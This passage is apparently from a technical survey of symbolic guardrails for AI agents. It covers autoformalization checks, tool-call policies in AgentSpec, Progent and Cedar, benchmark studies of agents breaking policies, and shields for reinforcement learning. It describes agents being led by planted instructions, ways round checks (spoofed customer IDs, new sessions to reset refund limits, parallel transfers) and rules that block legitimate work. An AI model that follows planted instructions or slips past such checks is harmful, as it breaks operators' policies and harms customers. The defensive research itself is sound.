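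Amazon's marketing, by contrast, claims "up to 99% accuracy". The figure appears in the headline of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which announced the product's general release, and again in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are right. By that measure, the service scored 42.4% in An and colleagues' main test and 61.3% on the reviewed Ryanair policy. "Up to" allows for better results elsewhere, but the 99.4% in the paper doesn't support a claim of 99% accuracy in this sense.

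Nobody independent of Amazon appears to have published a test of the service. Almost all of the CAV paper's authors work at AWS, and they have not released their modified version of ConditionalQA, so others can't repeat the measurement. Outsiders could test the service on their own data, preferably with mistakes that real chatbots have made. An and colleagues accept that their artificial errors may not resemble real ones.

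### Rules in the prompt instead of a solver

Translated rules can also be useful without a solver. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) used Amazon's service to generate more than 80 rules for financial analysis, such as the definition of return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. The rules were put in the prompt of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, which answered questions about four companies' financial reports without a solver checking its answers.

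A simple system that retrieved passages and answered from them got 52.4% of the facts right. Giving the agent a calculator, a Python environment and web search raised this to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%. An LLM judge scored the answers. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't give the number of questions, but all of their recall and hit rates for retrieval are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that there were only about 21. The tools clearly helped, but the 4.3 points gained from the rules would then amount to about one question, which is weak evidence that the rules helped.

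An and colleagues tried something similar with their panel of LLM judges, giving them the translated rules instead of the original document. The judges' soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, and they confirmed 24.7% of the correct answers. The full service had slightly higher soundness, at 99.4%, but confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers. Some of the service's caution may therefore come from the translated rules rather than the solver.

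### Checking the translations

The error rate of autoformalization depends on the model and the kind of text. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which access policies written by language models matched the correct ones in 45.8% of cases for models without reasoning and 93.7% for reasoning models. Even a translation that gives the right verdict can be wrong. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,591 model-written translations for training, and 697 of them led to the same solver verdict as a reference formula without being equivalent to it.

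Translating back and forth can reveal such errors without a reference formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a statement into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. The researchers tested it on two Texas legal codes, one on transportation and the other on parks and wildlife.

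Agreement between the two formulas is only limited evidence that the first is correct, because a faithful translation back into English preserves any mistake in it. If the first formula grants refunds after 24 hours instead of before, the English version and the second formula will contain the same error. Singh and colleagues tested round-trip translation on formulas that gave the right verdict but might have the wrong meaning, and it had an AUROC of only 0.578, barely better than guessing. However, they developed a competing method, and their test concentrated on errors that are especially hard to spot.

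Their own method is a reward model, a model trained to score the output of other models. It reads a problem and a formula and estimates the probability that the formula is a correct translation. For training, a solver compared each formula with a reference and labelled the pair equivalent only if neither formula could be true while the other was false. On 950 translations, the reward model's AUROC was 0.961, or 0.955 without the test problems that also occurred in the training data. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.500 because correct and incorrect translations led to the same verdict. The reward model needs no reference when in use, but it is another neural network, so it can predict that a translation is correct but cannot prove it.

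In AutoCedar, a system built by Vatsa and colleagues, a reviewer approves small pieces of a policy before a language model writes the whole policy. The policies are written in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Each piece expresses one sentence of the requirements, such as "No one may download a track that is under embargo". Software combines the approved pieces into limits on what the final policy must allow and deny, and it reports conflicting requirements before the model writes the policy. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify. The same ambiguity left the airline's third answer undetermined.

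The model then proposes a policy, and a solver checks it against the limits and returns any violation for repair. Of 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 (89%), while the same model writing policies directly did so in 132 (66%).

AutoCedar still depends on the reviewer, who may also be a language model. In one example, a policy is meant to let band members download only their own band's album. If the approved vocabulary records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, because every later formula uses the same vocabulary.

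*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) allows a formula to differ from the statement it translates. If an operator is going to enforce a rule, the formula only has to forbid everything the statement forbids, and it may also forbid some harmless things. The method generates several candidate formulas, and a solver arranges them from strict to loose in an "entailment graph".

A policy might require that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. A strict formula for this might demand security certificates from both computers and a signed token that authorises the payment, while a looser one might demand only the certificates. A language model then checks whether the extra requests that the looser formula allows still meet the requirement. If the service must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of authorisation for payments, the model should answer no, and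 the search keeps the strict formula. Forbidden requests get through only if the model wrongly answers yes, because a wrong no just makes the rule stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber tested this method on 20 security statements from AWS, where they both work. Experts judged every formula it selected safe to enforce, whereas choosing the formula that most candidates agreed on gave an unsafe result in five cases. Acar and Goldweber prove that the method's selection is always safe if the language model never wrongly answers "yes". In a test on 152 other statements, they confirmed three unsafe selections. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that an LLM judge had flagged.

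## Fixed checks on what an agent may do

Amazon's chatbot guardrail needs language models to turn every answer into a formula before a solver can check it. A check on an agent's tool calls avoids that step, because the agent already has to give the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. Ordinary code can decide whether `cancel_ticket` may run on ticket K7Q2, however persuasive the conversation was. A programmer still has to turn the written policy into code, but only once, before the agent starts work.

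### Six checks on a cancellation

Hong and colleagues distinguish six kinds of check that need no learned model. Five of them fit into the airline's tool for cancelling a ticket:

```
def cancel_ticket(call, session):
    if not fits_format(call):                      # schema constraint
        return error("malformed call")
    if not session.authenticated:                  # order of calls
        return error("authenticate the customer first")
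    ticket = database.find(call.ticket_id)
    if ticket.owner != session.user:               # argument validation
        return error("not this customer's ticket")
    if ticket.first_departure <= now():            # argument validation
        return error("part of the trip has been flown")
    if not yes_no_buttons("Cancel " + ticket.summary + "?"):
        return error("customer did not confirm")   # user confirmation
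    refund = database.cancel(ticket)
    show("Ticket cancelled. Refund: " + refund)    # response template
```

The schema constraint rejects calls that don't fit the tool's format, such as one with no ticket number. A well-formed call can still contain the wrong ticket number, so argument validation checks the call against the airline's records. The rule on the order of calls blocks the cancellation until the customer has logged in.

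The security of the ownership check depends on where the customer's ID comes from. In Hong and colleagues' version, the agent supplies the ID as an extra argument. If nothing else ties that ID to the person in the conversation, an attacker could get the agent to enter the ticket owner's ID. The code above takes the ID from the login session instead. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between facts from a login token, which the language model can't alter, and arguments that the model fills in.

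User confirmation works better when code requests it than when the agent does. An agent instructed to ask first can fail to ask, or it can describe one ticket and cancel another. The component that carries out the action also needs the details of what the user approved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mail service that correctly validates a credential but receives only a general permission to send, without the limits on recipient and content that the user approved. AWS warns that relying on people to approve actions can lead to approval fatigue.

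The response template fills a fixed message with the refund from the database, so the agent can't promise a different amount.

The sixth kind, an information-flow limit, belongs in the tools that read data. Hong and colleagues give the example of keeping information about other passengers from reaching the agent. The simplest way to do this is to have the lookup tool return only the logged-in customer's bookings.

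### AgentSpec

A company with three tools can put its checks in the tools' code. AWS argues that checks scattered over many tools become hard to audit, and several teams have built small languages that keep the rules in one place. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, write each rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response:

```
rule @flown_ticket
trigger cancel_ticket
check   flown
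enforce stop
end
```

The programmer supplies `flown` as a Python function. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have a language model reconsider the step, although the last option makes the guardrail depend on a learned model again.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With handwritten rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules probably blocked some legitimate work. One rule, against pouring liquids in the wrong place, covers 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. It allows pouring only onto listed objects, so it would also stop the agent from watering an unlisted plant.

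Rules about computer code were harder to get right. AgentSpec flagged 333 programs that a coding agent tried to run, and the team judged 58 of them harmless. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write new rules for each task. If a passenger asks to cancel ticket K7Q2, the model might produce one rule:

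```
allow cancel_ticket when ticket_id == "K7Q2"
```

Progent blocks every call that its rules don't allow. As the agent gathers information, the model can propose new rules, but instructions planted in that information could influence the model. A solver therefore compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked, such as cancelling ticket M1X9, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. Shi and colleagues show that this check prevents the set of permitted calls from growing without approval.

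Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with such planted instructions, and the agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. The solver's check blocked nothing in this test, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the rules written at the start of each task, which on their own cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to do.

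Hong and colleagues list Progent as a symbolic guardrail, but by their own definition it was neural in this test, because a language model wrote the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that it does not address attacks on the agent's text answers.

The AgentDojo test also included three trained classifiers that look for planted instructions. Shi and colleagues report that all three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. This is direct evidence in favour of rules over learned detectors, but only for one kind of attack.

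### Cedar

Cedar, the language in which AutoCedar writes access policies, comes from AWS, which now uses it for agents too. Simplified, two rules for the airline look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel_ticket", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel_ticket", resource)
when { resource.firstDeparture <= context.now };
```

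The policy language Cedar blocks any call that no `permit` rule covers, and a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit`. Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier calls. These restrictions allow software to translate policies into formulas for a solver. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable.

An engineer can use the solver to compare two versions of a policy before deploying the new one. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The solver reports that the new version is more permissive.

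Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, which can undermine a ban. If a booking has no departure time, for example, Cedar might ignore the `forbid` rule above, and the `permit` rule would then allow the cancellation. A validator catches many such mistakes beforehand by comparing the rules with a list of the fields that each tool provides.

*Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, reports that it performs far better than two rivals, OpenFGA and Rego. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to use Cedar rules for agents in a finished product since March 2026. The product checks each call at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would never allow.

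### Rules about earlier steps

Some tool calls are dangerous only in combination. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive files and then contacts an outside server. A rule can allow each action and still block the combination, but only if the guardrail keeps a record of what the agent has done.

Cedar keeps no such record, so AWS built an extension called Dogwood. A rule in *Temporal policies*, part of AWS's documentation for the product, permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. Dogwood can also count calls or add up amounts.

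Such rules can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example where transfers may total at most $5,000. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before the bank has completed any of them. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three, or $6,000. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requested transfers instead of completed ones, blocks the third.

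Memory has other drawbacks. Cedar's solver tools can't analyse rules about earlier steps, so an operator who adds them can no longer prove things about the policy. The record also covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session's ID, so a caller can get around a limit of three refunds per session by opening a new session after every third refund.

Information-flow rules track data instead of calls. Code around the tools attaches a label to each result, and other rules refer to the labels:

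```
look_up_booking(...)   result is private to this customer
read_web_page(...)     result is untrusted
send_email(to, text)   forbid if text is private and to is not the customer
```

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Fides, a system that labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is. Because a language model draws on everything in its prompt, a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes after reading a private booking as private, even a harmless email to a hotel. Checks can also block permitted work if a tool's description lists effects the tool can't have.

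### How many rules fixed checks can enforce

The most thorough study of such checks is by Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They began with 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, taken from preprints published between January 2022 and March 2026. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 gave only goals with undefined terms, such as "private" information. Together these make up 85% of the 80. Only seven stated requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions, and the team could not classify the other five.

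Without stated requirements, a benchmark's labels can contradict each other. In one test for sales agents, the agent must refuse to say whether a potential customer is "qualified" in light of "recent discussions", because the answer would violate privacy. In another task it must answer almost the same question, so no rule could satisfy both labels.

The team then asked which requirements code could enforce. They chose the airline version of τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They also used MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It has no safety policy of its own, so GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements for it, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38. Many sentences in the three policies only give information, such as what a user's profile contains. After excluding these and others that place no demand on the agent, the team had 126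 requirements.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed checks | Share of these needing only argument validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 66% |

Schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raise the share of requirements that simple checks can handle to 95%. A one-line check would stop a refund for a flight already flown, for example. Only five requirements, all medical, need rules about earlier steps or information flow, yet much of the research on symbolic guardrails concerns these two harder methods.

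The total of 93 is based on the researchers' own judgement of what code could enforce. They wrote checks for most of the requirements but left out ten medical ones because they lacked the expertise to, for instance, list the right dosage units for each drug. The machine-written medical policy also lowers the average. In the two policies written by people, fixed checks could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%.

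### Running agents with and without checks

In the last part of the study, agents ran the three benchmarks with the checks on and with them off. The prompt included the full policy in both cases. With the checks off, the same code recorded violations but didn't block them. The p-value is the probability of a difference in completed tasks at least as large as the one observed if the checks had no effect.

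| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, checks off | Tasks completed, off / on | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 / 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 / 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 / 0.67 | below 0.01 |
| The same, with general web-request tools when off | GPT-5 | 39% | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.27 |

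Hong and colleagues also created 50 medical tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break a rule. Without checks, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62% of runs, or 78% with the general tools. With checks, the recorded violation rate was zero in every test.

The checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks in any of the five comparisons, which is evidence against the common objection that strict rules make agents less useful. But the improvement is statistically significant in only two of them. For GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, it is one extra task out of 50. The airline tests have so few tasks that their results are also consistent with a small loss.

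Hong and colleagues suggest that the gains come from the error messages. An agent that tries to cancel a flight that has already been flown learns which rule it broke and can try something else. The scoring may also contribute, at least on τ²-Bench, which compares the final database with the correct one. Blocking a wrong change can therefore be enough to make a failed task succeed.

### Zero violations by construction

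The violation rate of zero isn't really a measurement, because the same code blocks violations when the checks are on and counts them when the checks are off. The rate would be zero even if a programmer had misread a rule.

Policy compliance rose from 0.83 to 0.97 on CAR-bench's own measure, which relies partly on an LLM-as-a-judge. This is better evidence that the checks work, because it doesn't come from the checks themselves.

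The violation rates without checks may be somewhat too high. Some checks need information that the original tools don't ask for, such as the customer's ID. The team therefore paused the agent, asked it to repeat the call with the extra information, and then let it continue as before. If the agent couldn't supply the information, they counted the run as a violation, even though the action itself might have been permitted.

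The medical result also covers only the 23 rules that the team turned into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate more of the same policy into Cedar and replayed recorded runs through the new rules. The new rules would have blocked 167 (55.7%) of 300 ordinary runs recorded with the original checks on. Mondl and colleagues count these as violations of the rest of the policy.

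Their rules may instead be too strict. They blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Hong and colleagues scored about 200 runs in this condition (67%) as successful, but Cedar allowed only 133. Unless the replayed runs differ from theirs, Cedar blocked more than 60 runs that had completed their task. Some of these runs may have broken a real rule, such as the requirement that the agent restate the patient's identity before a change. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under their rules, although they warn that developers switch off guardrails that interfere too often.

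Hong and colleagues compared fixed checks with a policy in the prompt. They didn't test a neural guardrail, so their study can't show whether fixed checks prevent more violations than a classifier or a judge would. In the same comparison, replacing GPT-4o with a better model, GPT-5, also cut violations on τ²-Bench from 52% to 20%. Newer models may break even fewer rules, but a lower violation rate doesn't rule out any particular action, and Hong and colleagues want some actions ruled out in high-stakes uses.

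### Requirements that need judgement

Fixed checks could not enforce 33 of the 126 requirements, or 26%. Some of these concern tone, such as a rule that the medical assistant stay neutral. Others forbid fabrication. For example, the airline's agent may give only information that came from the customer or a tool, but code can't recognise an invented fact in free text. The rule on compensation is among those that depend on common sense.

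Fixed checks also can't enforce some rules about procedure, even though code can enforce the order of tool calls. The airline's agent has to ask for the customer's details before the trip details, and it can ask both questions without calling a tool. An engineer could enforce that order by splitting the job between two agents and starting the second only when the first has finished, but that means redesigning the system.

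Hong and colleagues recommend neural guardrails for these requirements, such as a judge that checks for fabricated statements. They would use such guardrails only for what code can't handle, because each one costs money to run and leaves some risk.

The 26% is a share of rules and doesn't measure harm. Hong and colleagues mention Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer in 2024 after its chatbot misled him about a refund. No check on tool calls would have prevented this, because the chatbot had only written a wrong answer.

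### Agents without a fixed job

All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole cover agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. An airline can list its agent's 16 tools and decide what each may do, but a general assistant may have a browser and a command line. The same command that deletes a temporary file can delete a company's accounts. In a browser, cancelling a ticket may be a click at some position on a page, with no ticket number for code to check. For this reason, Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle agents that work through a graphical interface.

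Designers of general-purpose benchmarks mostly rely on common sense instead. One benchmark requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, although the agent's instructions don't tell it to put safety before obedience. Few people would object to that, but Hong and colleagues disagree with another benchmark that classes an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and misses what the user meant. They argue that following the instruction exactly may be safer when the agent is working on a medical record.

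Progent uses narrow rules written for each task, so it doesn't need a complete list in advance. Hong and colleagues object that either a language model has to write those rules, which brings back the unreliability, or users have to state a precise policy for every request. Even perfect rules for a task leave the agent some choices. If a user asks for any flight to Rome under $500, the rules have to allow every such flight, so a seller can plant text on a web page that leads the agent to pick the worst one.

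## Shields for systems trained by reinforcement learning

A fixed check on a tool call blocks an action that would break a rule immediately. For machines that move, this can be too late, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. A shield therefore rules out actions that could lead to a violation later.

Shields come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its strategy to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. During training it tries actions whose effects it doesn't know yet, and some of these actions are dangerous. A shield removes actions that could violate a rule, or makes the agent less likely to choose them, during training and afterwards.

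### A game between the agent and its environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the original construction with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn how to use as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new position for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, which ShieldAgent also uses, the rules look roughly like this:

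```
always (level > 0 and level < 100)
always (if the valve closes, it stays closed for 3 seconds)
always (if the valve opens, it stays open for 3 seconds)
```

An engineer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen but not how likely it is. In the model, up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out energy use, which is irrelevant to the rules.

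Software turns the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any flow that the model allows, and the agent picks a valve position. The environment wins if the agent ever breaks a rule. To solve the game, the software first discards every state that violates a rule. It then discards every state in which no action is certain to avoid the discarded states, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can follow the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

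The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres and reach the limit of 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve may open again.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden ones, so the operator has to keep the shield on after training.

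### What the proof covers

The agent never breaks a rule, however it learns, and always has at least one permitted action, provided that the tank starts in the winning region, the sensors report its state correctly, and water never flows faster than the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the model allows later events that would make a violation unavoidable.

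The proof depends entirely on the model of the environment, not on what is inside the agent, so the agent can be a neural network too large to verify directly. Suppose the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres per second, which the model excludes. Under the rules of the game, every later action by the agent then counts as safe, so a shield built exactly to this definition would stop blocking actions once the leak began. An engineer could add an alarm or a fallback, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

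### Tolerating some risk

A shield of this kind blocks any action that carries even a small chance of an unavoidable violation later. On an icy road, that could rule out driving altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore describes shields that allow small risks. In tests with Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, the shielded agents committed fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones.

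However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common type of shield, the δ-shield, doesn't guarantee any level of safety, because it judges each action separately and small risks can add up. Suppose a robot's route passes three points with a 10% chance of an accident at each. The robot could bypass the first two points but not the third, and the operator tolerates a total risk of 20%. If the robot takes only one of the avoidable risks, the total is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a δ-shield may permit it. At the second point, the same calculation permits the second avoidable risk. A robot that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which exceeds the operator's limit.

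Heck and colleagues also prove that if an operator tolerates some risk, no shield can be both safe and fully permissive in every environment. For example, suppose a robot is sent down a left or right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe path and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the operator tolerates a 50% risk of crashing. A robot that would take the shortcut only on the left is within the limit, but one that would take it in both corridors always crashes. When a robot on the left heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it may interfere with a strategy that is within the limit, but if it permits the shortcut in both corridors, it also allows the strategy that always crashes.

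A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other corridor, and in Heck and colleagues' tests it permitted only the actions that a shield with no risk tolerance would permit. An optimistic shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. A third type starts out strict and uses records of the agent's behaviour to permit more actions, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It was safe and much more permissive, but it can need many records.

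### Reweighting actions by their safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities to change how often the agent chooses each action. A neural network estimates probabilities from the camera image, such as a 0.8 probability that there is an obstacle ahead. A ProbLog program contains the rules, such as one giving a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. The probability that accelerating is safe is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The engineer has to describe only the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

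The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe. It then divides by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

```
new P(action) = P(action) × P(safe | action) / sum over all actions
```

Here is the calculation for a more dangerous situation, alongside a hard shield that simply forbids the first action:

| Action | Agent's probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Probabilistic shield | Hard shield |
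|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| brake | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| turn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

If the safety estimates are right, the chance that the next action is safe rises from 0.48 to 0.78 with the probabilistic shield and to 0.86 with the hard one. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this chance, but they don't prove that it stays above any minimum. In the example, the agent still accelerates about one time in ten.

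The main advantage of reweighting is in training. With a hard shield, the usual methods ignore the shield's rejections when they update the agent, so it can settle on a poor strategy. The reweighting formula changes smoothly, so the training method can account for the shield's effect. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows as the shielded strategy becomes less safe. They prove that the combination converges to an optimal strategy if the safety information is perfect.

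Chatterji and colleagues see PL-Guard's use of ProbLog as related to these shields, although a shield steps in before the agent acts.

### Shields compared with penalties and learned critics

The main neural alternative to a shield is to subtract a penalty from the reward after each violation. An agent trained this way must commit some violations before it learns to avoid them, and it may keep committing them if the other rewards are large enough.

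Yang and colleagues tested their shield in three games, with two versions of each. In Stars and Pac-Man, the agent collects stars while avoiding fires, which move in Pac-Man. In Car Racing, it has to stay off the grass. The table shows averages across versions when neural networks detect the positions of the fires or grass from images. Violations are cumulative over training, and both measures range from 0 to 1.

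| Method | Violations, Stars and Pac-Man | Violations, Car Racing | Reward, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Penalty only | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Hard shield | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Probabilistic shield only | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Probabilistic shield and penalty | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Combining a shield with a penalty led to the fewest violations and earned slightly more reward than using no safety measures. But in Car Racing, the penalty alone worked better than either shield alone, and the hard shield was worse than no safety measures. A hard shield always enforces its rules, and these rules are incomplete because the sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed. The car can therefore slide onto the grass after an action that the rules classify as safe.

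Even the best method was far from eliminating violations. In the one-ghost version of Pac-Man, there were still roughly 4,500 during training (a score of 0.65 on a scale that ends at 7,000).

Yang and colleagues argue for probabilities because sensors are unreliable, and a hard shield has to round every reading to yes or no. But their results don't show that the rounding matters much. The full method's average violation score was 0.34 against the hard shield's 0.58 with perfect sensors, and 0.33 against 0.55 with neural sensors. Its advantage therefore probably comes from how the agent trains. The comparison also favours the full method somewhat, because the team chose the weight of the penalty separately for each game to get the fewest violations. The penalty uses the same rules and sensors as the shield, so it isn't purely neural.

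Earlier tests also compared shields with penalties. In a small grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues found that an unshielded agent with large penalties never earned as much reward as a shielded one. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. These shields had good information, such as an exact model of the grid or the car's true position. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent on slippery ground next to lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

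Lagrangian methods adjust the size of the penalty automatically during training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) says that these methods often work well in practice but can't guarantee safety at any given time.

A learned safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation later. An operator can use these estimates to block actions without needing a written model of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) builds a shield on such a critic and proves that the shield is safe as long as the critic is accurate enough. The theory covers only environments without randomness. The accuracy condition is hardest to meet early in training, when the critic has been trained on few violations, and *ProSh* suggests a larger safety margin for that stage. A written model is easier to inspect than a critic,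 but this doesn't show that critics cause more accidents.

### Learning the model from data

Engineers often don't know how an environment behaves, such as how often a robot slips on a wet floor. They can estimate this from trials, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may be unsafe. For example, if the robot didn't slip in 100 trials, the best single estimate is that it never slips.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a range instead. With 100 trials and no slips, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of slipping runs from 0 to 3.6%. The shield assumes the worst probability in each range, but it needs all the ranges to be right at once. To be 95% sure that 1,000 ranges are all right, the upper limit for each has to rise to about 10%, which may leave the robot hardly any permitted actions. With 10,000 trials instead of 100, that limit falls to about 0.1%.

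The shield also keeps a risk budget for the whole run. At each step, the agent has to state how much risk it will take in each situation that could come next, and the average can't exceed what is left of its budget. This avoids the problem of the two corridors because the agent has to commit to a split, such as all the risk in the left corridor and none in the right, before it knows which corridor it will enter.

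The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence in the data, the agent obeys the rule with at least the required probability. In tests on media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, these shields met the required level, while shields based on single estimates often fell short when they had a small or moderate number of samples. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. When data were scarce, the agents earned less reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the team couldn't build a shield. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A simulator can provide them safely, but if it differs from the real environment, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

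### Other agents

A shield can treat other robots or drivers in the environment as opponents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent that an adversary is trying to catch. The shield accounts for every move the adversary could make, so the agent can focus on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

In crowded places, this caution may leave the shield with no action it can permit. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor and each has to assume that the other may ram it, neither has an action that is sure to be safe. The engineer could assume that the other robot will brake, which would permit more actions, but the safety guarantee would then hold only if it does brake. Each additional robot also makes the game larger. If one robot can be in 100 positions, three robots can be in a million combinations of positions.

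### Size, sensors and the last safe action

Building a shield for a small model takes little time. Alshiekh and colleagues needed less than a second for the tank and about two seconds for the driving simulation. The driving shield needed only information about which walls were close to the car. A shield can therefore protect an agent in a very complicated environment if the safety rules depend on only a few facts. Safety rules for city driving depend on many more, and each one multiplies the number of states in the model.

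Looking further ahead is also expensive. Yang and colleagues compiled the rules for Pac-Man into a probabilistic circuit, which R²-Guard also uses, and measured how it grew:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to evaluate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not measured |

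A delay of 27 seconds is too long for a car's braking decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that future events may also be cumbersome to specify exactly.

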